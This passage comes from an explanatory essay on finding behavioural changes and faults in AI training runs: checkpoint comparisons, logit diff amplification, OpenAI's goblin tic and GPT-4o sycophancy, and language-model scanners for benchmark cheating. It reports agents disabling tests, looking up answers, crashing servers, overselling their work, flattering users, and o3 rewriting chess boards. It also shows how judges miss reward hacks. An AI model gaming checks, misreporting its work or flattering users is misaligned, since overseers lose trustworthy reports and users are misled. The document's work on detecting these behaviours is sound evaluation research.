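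The reader shouldn't know which output is newer, since someone who expects the new model to be pushier will tend to find that it is. A program can shuffle the order within each pair and reveal it only after the reader has written down the differences. It is better to ask how the outputs differ than which is newer. People in the Diplomacy study answered the second question no better than chance. Asking only which output is better can also hide how they differ. In *OpenThoughts-Agent*, a language model preferred the trained agent in 25 of 30 pairs from one run and 22 of 30 from another, even though the first agent had mostly learned to make more tool calls and the second to make fewer.

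A single checkpoint gives different answers to the same prompt on different tries, so some of the differences between two checkpoints' outputs are due to chance. The reader can estimate how many by mixing in control pairs, in which both outputs come from the same checkpoint. Suppose one output seems clearly more flattering in 12 of 30 real pairs and in 11 of 30 control pairs. Then the 12 cases alone aren't evidence of a change. They would be evidence if the later checkpoint had written the more flattering output in 11 of those 12, because chance would produce a split that uneven less than 1% of the time.

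Controls reduce the number of other outputs a reader has time for, but adding them to an automatic measurement takes little more than generating the extra outputs. *OpenThoughts-Agent* evaluated one checkpoint twice and found that its scores differed by 0.3 to 3.7 points on most benchmarks and by about 11 points on one with only 50 tasks. Mehta and Chen have a similar control because they ran the original model on two separate deployments. It never opened the inbox or the Slack messages in 74.3% of tasks on one deployment and 71.5% on the other. The version trained on tool use skipped them in 41.2% of tasks, a much larger difference than the one between deployments.

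The choice of prompts also affects which changes the pairs can show. Mehta and Chen took their pairs only from tasks that the trained version newly solved. Language models read up to 30 pairs for each version, and a second reading assigned the same type of failure in 29 of 30 pairs for one version and 23 of 30 for another. This is a good way to find out why scores rose, but it can't reveal tasks on which the model got worse. Counts over all attempts showed two such changes. The version trained on documents broke at least one rule in 40.0% of office tasks, up from 34.7%. The version trained to follow complex instructions met a requirement about indenting lines in 33.3% of attempts, down from 56.9%, often because it put the lines in a code block whose markers broke the pattern. Pairs drawn from random prompts could include such regressions.

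### Which earlier checkpoint to use

Comparing each checkpoint with the previous one is a poor way to detect drift. If a tic starts at 1% and becomes 15% more common with each checkpoint, its prevalence after ten steps is 1% × 1.15^10, or about 4%, even though no single step adds more than about half a percentage point.

*Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) defines a behavioral shift as a change from the previous checkpoint that exceeds a chosen threshold. With a threshold of one percentage point, the tic could quadruple without ever counting as a shift. A lower threshold would catch it in principle, but measuring such small changes takes very large samples. To compare prevalences p₁ and p₂ in two independent samples, the number of outputs needed from each checkpoint is approximately

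n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when nothing has changed, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change of this size. Because the difference is squared in the denominator, detecting a small change requires many more outputs.

| Comparison | Change in prevalence | Outputs needed from each checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| First step | 1% to 1.15% | about 74,000 |
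| Last step | 3.5% to 4% | about 20,000 |
| Five steps | 1% to 2% | about 2,300 |
| Ten steps | 1% to 4% | about 420 |

(The figures use unrounded prevalences except in the last row.) Comparing with a fixed early checkpoint therefore takes far fewer outputs than comparing neighboring checkpoints. Using the same prompts for both checkpoints can reduce the number needed further if some prompts elicit the behavior much more often than others.

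Even 420 outputs per checkpoint is far more than one person can read. Suppose a reader has time for 60 pairs, which is twice the reading budget. Statistical significance would require about six pairs in which only the later output has the tic and none in which only the earlier one does. (If the tic hadn't spread, six pairs that differ would all do so in the same direction only about 3% of the time.) Even if the tic's rate really rose from 1% to 4%, 60 pairs would have only about a 2% chance of showing so clear a result. Reading them can suggest that the tic is spreading, but measuring how common it is requires an automatic count.

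Large changes are much easier to detect. *LEGO-RL* (2026), a study of training for coding agents, used an automatic scan to count behaviors in 420 transcripts from the start of a training run and 420 from the end. The agent reread a file it had edited in 73.6% of transcripts at the start and 98.1% at the end. By the formula above, 28 transcripts from each end would have been enough to detect this increase. The share of transcripts in which the agent reproduced a failure before editing rose from 6.7% to 11.2%. Reliably detecting a change of that size takes about 630 transcripts from each end, so the evidence for this increase is weaker.

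Comparing the final checkpoint with a fixed early baseline can miss a behavior that rises and then falls. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) gave the same 76 prompts to 16 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open reasoning model. The prompts test for answers that involve deception, avoiding shutdown and similar behavior. A language model classified 25.0% of the answers as containing such behavior before reinforcement learning and preference training, 46.1% at step 200 of reinforcement learning, and 11.8% at the end.

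Comparing neighboring checkpoints wouldn't have been reliable here either. The increase from 34.2% at step 175 to 46.1% at step 200 is a difference of nine prompts, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap widely. The peak at step 200 is also uncertain because a second judge agreed with the first on only 55% of the answers there, compared with 88% at the end of the run. The decline over the whole run is better supported. Between the first and last checkpoints, 13 prompts stopped producing such answers and three started, and chance would produce a split this uneven about 2% of the time.

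A reasonable approach is to compare the newest checkpoint with a fixed early one and with a few in between. Comparing neighboring checkpoints is more useful later, for finding when a known change began.

### Automating the comparison

A language model can compare far more pairs of outputs than a person can. In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) have both models answer 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. A language model reads each pair of answers and lists the differences. They replace the labels "Model A" and "Model B" with a neutral placeholder, so that "A is more verbose" and "B is more verbose" count as the same kind of difference, and then cluster the descriptions by their embeddings.

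Next, a language model summarizes each cluster as one testable hypothesis, such as "provides short and concise answers". The program assigns the behavior to the model that most descriptions in the cluster named, and drops the cluster if fewer than 65% named that model. A judge first checks the hypotheses against the original pairs, then tests them on 500 new prompts. For each pair, it labels the behavior as stronger in the first output, stronger in the second, or absent. The program doesn't tell the judge which model the behavior was assigned to, and it randomly swaps the order of the outputs.

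The test on new prompts gives each hypothesis two scores:

frequency = pairs in which the judge finds the behavior / all pairs

accuracy = pairs in which the judge picks the predicted model / pairs in which it finds the behavior

Earlier work used a single score equivalent to frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1). Kempf and colleagues separate frequency from accuracy because very different hypotheses can get the same score. A behavior that appears in 10% of pairs and always points to the right model scores 0.1, and so does one that appears in every pair and points to the right model 55% of the time.

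They compared this procedure with one based on a sparse autoencoder, the kind of network Yan and colleagues used on the Diplomacy games. The autoencoder method passes both models' outputs through a third model and looks for internal features that are active more often on one model's outputs. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which introduced the method, reported that it found bigger differences at a lower cost than two language-model baselines. Against the improved baseline, Kempf and colleagues found no clear winner on accuracy, frequency or how interesting the hypotheses were. The main difference was that language models described behavior, while the autoencoder often picked out words and symbols. For example, when a preview version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used more tables, the autoencoder method reported more pipe and hyphen characters. A direct count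 confirmed that the share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%.

Both methods also worked on a small model that the researchers had fine-tuned to give risky financial advice. The language-model procedure found that the model gave harmful advice, with 100% accuracy and a frequency of 3.4%. That frequency is only 17 of the 500 new pairs, so by the reasoning behind the rule of three, the true accuracy could be as low as about 84%. Only this procedure found that the model's average answer length had fallen from 496 tokens to 68.

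Both methods failed to detect the main change in a model fine-tuned to assume that its user is a woman, though they found real side effects, such as shorter and more repetitive answers. The model made the assumption when asked what to wear to a wedding, but only 57 of the 1,000 prompts seemed likely to elicit it. The researchers sampled 200 answers to each of those 57 prompts from both models, and fewer than 7% of either model's answers showed the assumption. A better comparison method wouldn't have helped with those prompts, but prompts chosen to leave the user's gender open might have.

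False findings are another risk, because a language model asked to describe a difference will usually come up with one. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter test. Each hypothesis is generated from about 20 pairs of outputs on related prompts. A second language model then uses the hypothesis to score new outputs without being told which model wrote them. A hypothesis passes if the scores separate the two models, after a correction that keeps the expected share of false findings among passing hypotheses to at most 5%.

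They tried the method on a model that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. On prompts about personality and values, none of 135 hypotheses passed, as one would hope if little had changed. On prompts about people and other named subjects, about 10 of 50 passed, and these described vaguer and less accurate answers. After Pope and colleagues directly edited ten facts in another model's weights, the method found that the model often drifted into writing about Albania, Belarus or the Soviet Union, apparently because some of the edits concerned such places. A benchmark of yes-or-no questions on the same personality prompts had shown almost no change.

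Pope and colleagues put the cost at about nine cents per hypothesis, but they warn that the procedure may miss rare failures because it relies on typical outputs. A behavior in 4% of outputs would appear in fewer than one of 20 pairs on average. For a tic with fixed wording, it is simpler and may work better to have a program count every phrase in 10,000 outputs from each checkpoint. The tic would go from about 100 outputs to 400, a large enough difference to stand out even among 100,000 candidate phrases.

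### Amplifying the difference

Instead of looking for small differences between two checkpoints, one can make them larger. At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a score called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*, a 2025 research update by Aranguri and McGrath, computes these scores from the models before and after training and combines them:

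amplified logit = logit after + α × (logit after − logit before)

The program samples a token from the amplified scores, adds it to the text and repeats. In terms of probabilities, each token gets a weight proportional to

p_after × (p_after / p_before)^α

With α = 1, a token that training made twice as likely has its weight doubled again. With α = 20, a token that became only 10% more likely gets almost seven times the weight. These changes accumulate over the tokens of a response.

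In one test, Aranguri and McGrath fine-tuned a small Llama model on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. When asked about marriage trouble, the model gave a harmful answer roughly once in 10,000 attempts. With amplification at α = 0.3, the rate rose to one in 30. A reader would need about 30,000 answers at the original rate to have a 95% chance of seeing a harmful one, but about 90 with amplification.

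The method may also give early warning of harmful behavior. The researchers studied one harmful request during the reinforcement learning of a small OLMo 2 model. The model refused in all 50,000 attempts before training and again after 5% of training, but by the end it complied in one of 100. After 5% of training, the amplified version already complied in one of 25 attempts.

Amplified text comes from a mixture that nobody trained or plans to release, so it doesn't show how often a behavior occurs and may not show what form it takes. In the OLMo test, the early amplified model complied four times as often as the finished model. A larger α also makes the text less coherent. Some of the published answers that a language model labeled harmful look fairly mild, such as advice to build a friendship with the husband before leaving him. Amplification may also enlarge accidental changes that would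 never have mattered. A useful control would be to amplify the difference between two checkpoints separated by a small amount of harmless training and count the alarming outputs.

The method needs the token scores of both models, which outsiders often can't get. A later paper, *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, tests a related technique on 56 models with implanted behaviors. It reports that the technique also works when a version with safety instructions in its prompt replaces the original model. As with steering, a reader should treat amplified outputs as leads and look for the same behavior in ordinary samples.

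### How OpenAI traced the goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the best-documented case of a verbal tic spreading across model versions. After the company released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began to look into its verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked the team to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The absolute level didn't seem alarming, and OpenAI didn't pursue the matter for a few months.

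The 175% increase made the word 2.75 times as common, but a reader could hardly have detected the change. If the word had started at one in 10,000 replies, a reliable comparison would have required about 96,000 replies from each version. The count across ChatGPT had more than enough data, but it wasn't a matched comparison, since users may have asked GPT-5.1 different things.

Employees and users noticed a larger increase with GPT-5.4, and a second analysis found that it was concentrated in one of the personalities ChatGPT let users choose. This personality, "Nerdy", had instructions to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. It produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, a rate per response about 78 times that of the rest of ChatGPT. A general trend towards using the word would have been spread more evenly across personalities.

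The instructions explained part of this, but OpenAI suspected that training was amplifying the habit. The team used its coding agent, Codex, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality favored the outputs with these words in 76.2% of the audited datasets. If the words had no connection with the reward, that figure would be about 50%. A figure of 76.2% requires at least 21 datasets, and even with only 21, chance would produce a split this lopsided about 3% of the time.

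This comparison was between outputs from one model, whereas a matched pair compares outputs from two models. The outputs were for the same task, so an easy or naturally playful task couldn't explain the higher rewards. The comparison doesn't prove that the grader rewarded the word itself, because outputs with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways. But training would make the word more common in either case.

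The reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, yet the habit also appeared without them. OpenAI tracked the words during training under both conditions, found that their use increased by nearly the same proportion, and concluded that the style had transferred from one condition to the other. It also describes a feedback loop in which outputs from reinforcement learning become examples for later fine-tuning, which makes the model even more likely to use the words. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many uses of "goblin" and "gremlin". The search also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tics, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

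OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favored creatures and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 had already started training, and employees noticed it mentioning creatures as soon as they tested it in Codex. Outsiders noticed too, and Futurism's *Creature Feature* describes a user whose Codex brought up a "goblin with a flashlight" while discussing a bug fix. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex to suppress such mentions.

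People noticed the goblins before anyone measured them, and comparisons then showed how much the habit had grown and where it came from. An earlier case at OpenAI went worse because the company overruled a warning from its testers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an April 2025 update to GPT-4o made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. Before the launch, some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, though they didn't identify sycophancy as the problem. Automatic evaluations looked good, and in A/B tests, which give different users different versions, people seemed to like the new one. OpenAI launched the update and began to withdraw it three days later.

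The A/B test also compared two versions, but it measured approval. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers, so a test based partly on the same ratings was unlikely to expose the sycophancy. Examining how the answers differed might have worked better. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, suggest that an automatic comparison of the models' internal activity could have flagged the problem before release, but nobody has shown that it would have.

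### Flaws that both checkpoints share

A comparison can't reveal a flaw that is equally common in both checkpoints. If a model fell into endless repetition before training and still does so just as often, the pairs will show no change. A comparison also can't reveal that the grader marks correct work wrong (C), since the model's answers may be fine at both checkpoints.

Such flaws can survive further training. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) examined unintended habits that the open Tülu 3 models had picked up from examples during supervised fine-tuning. The habits sometimes grew stronger and sometimes weaker during two later stages, preference training and reinforcement learning. The researchers couldn't predict which would happen, but the habits generally didn't disappear. A reader who used the fine-tuned model as the baseline could mistake an inherited habit for normal behavior.

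An earlier baseline helps if the flaw arose during training, but older models may be too different to give useful pairs. Another option is to compare with a model from a different developer. Jiralerspong and Bricken compared the internal activity of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They found a feature specific to Qwen that controlled censorship and agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions, and one specific to Llama that controlled claims of American superiority. Either trait could look normal in a comparison of checkpoints from the same model. Their method requires access to both models' internals, and in tests with known answers it usually produced more false positives than the standard version. It also can't isolate a flaw that both models have, perhaps because they trained on much the same text.

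## Letting a model read everything and flag what matters

Comparing two checkpoints won't reveal a flaw they share, but a language model could look for such flaws by reading every transcript. People would then need to read only the transcripts it flagged. If that works well enough, sampling will no longer be needed. UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* describes open-source software for this, which runs scanners over thousands of transcripts in parallel.

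The argument is strongest for rare faults. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, had too many past evaluations to review by hand, so it used a scanner to search them for cheating. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* (Hamin and Edelman) reports how often cheating produced a successful solution. The last column below shows how many randomly chosen transcripts a person would have to read for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

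| Benchmark | How agents cheated | Share of transcripts | Random readings needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | Searched the internet for answers | 0.3% | about 1,000 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | Looked up or installed newer versions of the code | 0.1% | about 3,000 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks in order to pass tests | 0.2% | about 1,500 |
| CVE-Bench (known security flaws) | Crashed the server instead of exploiting the flaw | 4.8% | about 60 |

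The shares are lower bounds, but CAISI still changed its evaluations in response. Its *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* explains that the center now runs its coding evaluations offline and tells agents on CVE-Bench that crashing the server without using the intended flaw counts as a failure.

### Why scores are not enough

Kirgis and colleagues make the general case for analyzing transcripts systematically. People infer from a benchmark score that an agent has some skill, that the skill will be useful in practice, and that the agent is safe to deploy. Any of these inferences can be wrong without the score showing it.

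Their examples include an agent that "reproduced" a figure from a scientific paper by reading text files instead of running the code. Scores can also be too low. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, overly strict limits on numerical answers led evaluators to underestimate Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by 17%. Even a correct score may be a poor measure of usefulness, since software maintainers would reject about half of the solutions that pass SWE-bench.

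In their own study of the airline customer-service test, Kirgis and colleagues used a language model to look for cases where a simulated customer talked the agent into breaking company policy. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored similarly on reliability, but GPT-4 Turbo broke policy this way about four times as often.

Kirgis and colleagues answer two objections to reading transcripts. The first is that better benchmarks would make it unnecessary. They reply that designers can't foresee every shortcut an agent will find. The second is that only outcomes matter, so a success by an unexpected route is still a success. They reply that a benchmark is meant to predict performance elsewhere, where the shortcut may not exist. Both replies seem right, but they support reading transcripts by any method, not just with a model.

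The main objection to scanners is that a language model judge may be as unreliable as the agent it judges, and expensive. Kirgis and colleagues argue that looking for one specific behavior is much easier than acting coherently over thousands of steps, and that the judge needs to read each transcript only a few times. How far this holds depends on the question and on how well the scanner is built.

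### Building a scanner

The first step is to turn a general worry into a question that a transcript can answer. "Why did the agent fail?" is too broad, but a text search for "command not found" may settle whether the agent called a tool that wasn't installed. Questions that need judgment go to a language model with a rubric that defines the behavior and gives rules for deciding whether it occurred. For example, CAISI's *Background* defines cheating by what the evaluator meant to measure, so a reviewer doesn't have to guess whether the agent knew it was breaking a rule.

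*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* covers 8,600 real coding sessions and includes an unusually detailed rubric for "overselling", which means leading a user to believe work is more complete or better tested than it is. The judge model lists the agent's claims and looks for the evidence behind each one. It then excludes any claim that came with a specific caveat or made no difference to the user.

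The rubric's worked examples show where the boundaries lie. In one, an agent reported that it had verified a link on a web page, although it couldn't get past the page's login screen. The rubric classifies this as overselling, but not severe, and labels it a "tough call". Using this rubric, the judge found severe overselling in 1.8% of sessions from a public dataset.

Dubois and colleagues recommend adding an "other" category, so that the model can report problems that fit none of the definitions. They also suggest asking the model to give an explanation before its verdict and to cite the passages that support the verdict. Scanners sometimes report things that aren't in the transcript, and a person can check a cited passage quickly. The prompt should also clearly mark where the transcript begins and ends. During development, their scanner for the Cybench refusals sometimes carried on with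 the hacking puzzle instead of grading the attempt.

The judge often needs information from outside the transcript. CAISI's reviewer models mistook legitimate solutions to hacking puzzles for shortcuts, and became much more reliable once they had the intended solutions. In *BenchShield* (2026), a model that had only the task description, the transcript and the result was right about reward hacking 36.4% of the time, which is worse than random guessing. It missed 65% of the hacks and flagged 62.5% of the legitimate runs. People settling such cases also used the grader's source code and the environment's configuration.

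How readily a scanner should flag things depends on its purpose. CAISI started with deliberately "overzealous" reviewers, which might flag every internet search, and tightened the rules after people had read the results, an approach that suits discovery. False alarms were a bigger concern in the overselling study because its goal was to publish a rate, so a second model had to make the best case against each severe verdict before deciding whether to uphold it.

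### Precision and recall

To check a scanner, people label a set of transcripts themselves and compare their labels with its verdicts. Dubois and colleagues advise choosing transcripts with different outcomes, rubric categories and confidence levels, and including some that the scanner didn't flag. Ideally, the people labeling them don't know what the scanner decided. Two measures summarize the comparison:

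precision = real cases flagged / all transcripts flagged

recall = real cases flagged / all real cases

A third, F1, combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and reaches 1 only if both are perfect.

On 400 labeled samples, the refusal scanner had an F1 of 0.998 for detecting whether the agent refused, and it chose the right one of four levels of refusal 99.0% of the time. But one of the researchers assigned the labels, because the team considered refusal fairly objective. The team also checked its widened definition of an indirect refusal against the same validation set. Kirgis and colleagues recommend testing on transcripts that weren't used to refine the rubric, to avoid fitting it to a few familiar cases.

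In their own, harder test, they had two models look for flawed tasks in the airline benchmark, where a manual review had found 25 among the 50. GPT-5 flagged 35 tasks, including 23 of the 25, for a precision of 0.66 and a recall of 0.92. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33, including 24 of the 25, for a precision of 0.73 and a recall of 0.96. Measured against the same 25 tasks, an earlier manual review by researchers at Amazon had a precision of 0.83 and a recall of 0.80. The models missed fewer flaws than the Amazon researchers but raised more false alarms.

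Some of those apparent false alarms may have been real flaws. The Amazon researchers flagged four tasks that Kirgis and colleagues considered sound, and Sonnet 4.5 also flagged all four. Counting them as flawed would raise the model's precision to 0.85.

A precision measured on one collection doesn't carry over to another in which the fault is rarer. If p is the prevalence, r is the recall and f is the share of sound transcripts that the scanner wrongly flags, then

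precision = r × p / [r × p + f × (1 − p)]

Sonnet 4.5 flagged nine of the 25 tasks that the first review considered sound, so f was 36%. This lowered precision only moderately because half of the tasks were flawed. With the same error rates and a fault in 100 of 10,000 transcripts, the scanner would flag 96 real cases and 3,564 false ones, for a precision of 2.6%. The exploit in the invented run (B) is rarer, with 30 cases. Even a scanner that caught all 30 could wrongly flag at most about 0.3% of the other transcripts if half of its flags were to be real.

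### Narrow questions and open requests

A scanner is itself a rule for selecting what to read. It processes every transcript, but it tends to find what its question describes. Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 an exploit like the one on Commit0, in which a coding agent searched a project's saved history for the finished code. The model called this "a routine investigation step" and identified the problem only after the researchers gave it a report describing the exploit.

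Adding examples of known faults can help, but it can also narrow the search too much. Zhong and colleagues added six examples of cheating to a prompt that already told the judge to look for cheating. They measured AUC, the chance that a judge gives a randomly chosen cheating transcript a higher suspicion score than an honest one. AUC rose from 0.62 to 0.68 for GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model, but fell from 0.97 to 0.93 for GPT-5.4-mini. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the share of cheating that GPT-5.4-mini caught dropped from 86% to 58%. The researchers suggest that the examples made it focus on particular tricks.

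A model can also be asked a broader question, whether a transcript contains reward hacking of any kind, without being given a list of kinds. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tested this on 517 coding transcripts, about half of which contained a hack. The main measure was the average of the F1 scores for hacked and clean transcripts. GPT-5.2 did best but scored only 0.45 on single transcripts, while random guessing would score about 0.5. Claude Opus 4.5 was right about everything it flagged but missed most of the hacks. The models identified tampering with tests fairly well but did much worse on hacks that depend on context, such as using leaked information.

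Showing the judge several transcripts at once raised GPT-5.2's score to 0.63, probably because an odd solution stands out next to ordinary ones. The test may also be harder than real use, since a model wrote the transcripts under instructions to make the hacks subtle. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that a language model was highly effective at detecting unambiguous reward hacking on programming problems, and that adding hidden tests improved detection very little. Both results could hold if current models can spot a rewritten test file but often excuse a bad solution as poor engineering, as Deshpande and colleagues saw their judges do.

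The most open request is to report anything surprising. *Insights Generator* (Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues, 2026) presents a system built for such requests. Scout agents examine a sample of transcripts and propose hypotheses. Investigator agents then test each hypothesis on every transcript and reject any that the transcripts don't support. On a set of difficult academic questions, the system found that 94 of the 112 wrong answers that used Python came from code that ran without errors but implemented the wrong mathematical model.

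People who used the system's reports to improve an agent's prompts and tools raised its score by 30.4 percentage points, compared with 16.2 for the best alternative. This is good evidence that open requests can produce useful findings, but it doesn't show how many faults the system missed. The system also still depends on sampling, because the investigators can test only what a scout has proposed, and a scout that reads a small random sample will probably miss an exploit as rare as B.

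Other faults become clear only across several transcripts. In *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, Stein, Brown and colleagues group similar transcripts and let an agent search the groups for evidence of a stated problem. They applied this to 364 transcripts from the top entry on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, and found that the entry's developers had given the model correct answers in an instruction file. When the researchers replaced the affected results with those of the next-best entry using the same model, the score fell from 81.8% to 71.7%, which would have ranked 14th.

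The same method found nearly four times as many cases of reward hacking on Cybench as earlier audits had, so a scanner can greatly undercount cases even on a benchmark that others have already searched. On a labeled set of coding tasks, however, the method improved only slightly on judging transcripts one at a time, which already worked well there.

None of these studies measures the recall of a completely open request on real transcripts, which would require a full list of the faults in those transcripts. The studies also tested models from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may do better. For now, the evidence supports relying on a scanner much more for a well-defined question than for an open one.

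### Estimating what the scanner missed

Reading the flagged transcripts is enough to measure the scanner's precision, but to measure its recall, someone also has to read transcripts it didn't flag.

Suppose a scanner flags 120 of 10,000 transcripts and a person confirms that 90 are real cases, for a precision of 75%. The person then opens 300 of the 9,880 unflagged transcripts at random and finds no cases. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the share of missed cases is about 3/300, or 1%. That would be some 98 transcripts, so

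lowest plausible recall = 90 / (90 + 98) = 48%

The reader could therefore find nothing in 300 readings even if the scanner misses half of all cases. If the reader had found one missed case, the best estimate would be about 33 missed cases in total and a recall of 73%, but recall could plausibly be as low as 37%.

Showing that recall is high takes many more readings. To be 95% confident that the scanner caught at least 90% of the cases, the reader would have to read about 2,400 unflagged transcripts and find no misses. A reader who found none in 60 could rule out only a recall below about 15%. If the reader notices only half of the cases, the upper bound on missed cases doubles and the 48% lower bound on recall falls to about 31%.

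### Close calls and disagreements

Estimating recall requires a random sample of unflagged transcripts, but reading one is a slow way to improve the scanner. Transcripts near the cutoff are more informative for that purpose. If the scanner's confidence scores are accurate, its verdict will be wrong for about half of the transcripts it scores as 50% likely to be a case, but for only about one in a hundred of those it scores as 1% likely. Close calls also show where the rubric is unclear, and rewriting one rule may correct many verdicts.

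Disagreements between scanners are useful for the same reason. In CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), three models each rated their confidence from 1 to 10, and the published results count detections with an average of at least 5. Ratings of 9, 3 and 1 would average 4.3, so the transcript wouldn't count despite one model's high confidence. The 9 may reflect something the other two models missed, or a misreading of a harmless command. CAISI used such cases to find and rewrite unclear rules. Dubois and colleagues also suggest comparing different methods, such as a keyword search and a language model, since they are likely to make different mistakes.

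Agreement between models is weaker evidence that a verdict is correct. The three best models in the test by Deshpande and colleagues gave the same verdict 90.9% of the time, although none detected hacks reliably. Models that miss the same kind of fault will all confidently pass a transcript that contains it, so that transcript will never appear among the disagreements or close calls.

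## Do selected examples mislead the people who read them?

Most of the rules described so far help a reader find faults faster than random reading does, because they select batches with a higher share of faults. Even someone who knows that the highest-reward rollouts in the invented run overrepresent exploit B may read 18 cases of it in an afternoon and come away with the impression that the model cheats constantly. Critics of targeted examples worry about such impressions, while defenders reply that well-chosen examples teach people more about a model than ordinary ones do.

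*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) criticises research on "scheming", in which a model secretly pursues goals that conflict with human intentions, by comparing it with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. When a chimpanzee called Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird", researchers took it as evidence that she could combine words. They recorded the most impressive signs without working out how often such combinations would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace then documented every interaction between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers, and found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the right signs. Funding for the field collapsed after he published.

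Summerfield and colleagues point out that OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of its chess games against a strong program, while DeepSeek's R1 did so in only 8%. Researchers had reported that both models "often" cheat. A transcript of one such attempt could look much the same from either model, so readers also need to know how often each model does this.

The story of the apes is an analogy, so it can't show how much selected examples mislead people. To measure that, researchers need to know what the model can really do. The most direct evidence comes from agents that play simple games, because researchers can let them play thousands of times and record the results.

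### What viewers concluded from Frogger clips

Sequeira and Gervasio (2020), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, trained three agents to play Frogger. The player moves a frog across a road and then over a river, jumping between logs to reach a lilypad. Two frogs on lilypads complete a level, and the player has three lives. The "optimized" agent reached level 4.6 on average over 2,000 test games. The "high-vision" agent saw cars from so far away that it became overcautious on the road, and it averaged level 2.0. The "fear-water" agent, trained with a huge penalty for drowning, never reached a lilypad and so never left level 1.

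The researchers made short videos of each agent in eleven ways. Six of these methods used four clips of a single kind, each about five seconds long. Two of the kinds, "maxima" and "minima", depend on the agent's estimate of how much future reward each situation will bring. A maximum is a situation the agent values at least as highly as any that could come next, and a minimum is one it values no more highly than any that could come next. Both are moments within a game rather than whole high- or low-reward attempts, so a game that ends badly can contain maxima. "Certain" clips show situations in which the agent nearly always does the same thing, and "uncertain" clips show situations in which its actions vary. "Frequent" and "infrequent" clips show the situations it met most and least often.

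Three more videos were half one kind of clip and half the opposite kind, and one contained a clip of each of the six kinds. The last was a single longer sequence from a minimum to a maximum.

Sequeira and Gervasio recruited 82 people online and analyzed the answers of 77, after excluding those who did badly on a quiz about the game or rushed through the survey. Each person saw six of the eleven kinds of video, with all three agents side by side. Participants rated from 1 to 5 whether each "player" could reach advanced levels and whether it needed help. The researchers then compared the ratings with the levels the agents had reached and the lives they had lost.

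To do this, they converted the average ratings of the three agents into shares that add up to 1, with the share of agent i proportional to exp(x_i / τ). Here x_i is its average rating, and τ is a constant that controls how strongly the conversion magnifies differences. They converted the agents' true results in the same way. If p_i is the share from the ratings, q_i is the share from the true results and m_i is the average of the two, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is

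divergence = ½ × sum over i of p_i × log₂(p_i / m_i) + ½ × sum over i of q_i × log₂(q_i / m_i)

The score is 0 if the shares match exactly and 1 if they don't overlap at all. A low score means viewers had a good idea of how the agents compared.

| Clips in the video | Divergence for level | Divergence for need of help |
|---|---|---|
| Maxima only | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Minima only | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Certain only | 0.09 | 0.02 |
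| Uncertain only | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Frequent only | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Infrequent only | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| Maxima and minima | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Certain and uncertain | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| Frequent and infrequent | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| One of each kind | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| One sequence | 0.12 | 0.02 |

Viewers who saw only minima tended to think all three agents failed about equally. Adding maxima greatly reduced the error on both questions. But one-sided clips didn't always mislead viewers. Clips of high-certainty moments alone did as well as maxima and minima together. Viewers who saw only frequent moments judged the levels accurately but were very poor at judging which agents needed help, and infrequent moments had the reverse effect. Averaged over both questions, the error was 0.28 for the six one-sided videos and 0.09 for the three balanced ones. Balanced clips therefore seem to protect against the worst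 errors, though they don't beat every one-sided choice. The table has no margins of error, and the exponential conversion can turn small differences in ratings into large ones, so the smaller gaps may mean little.

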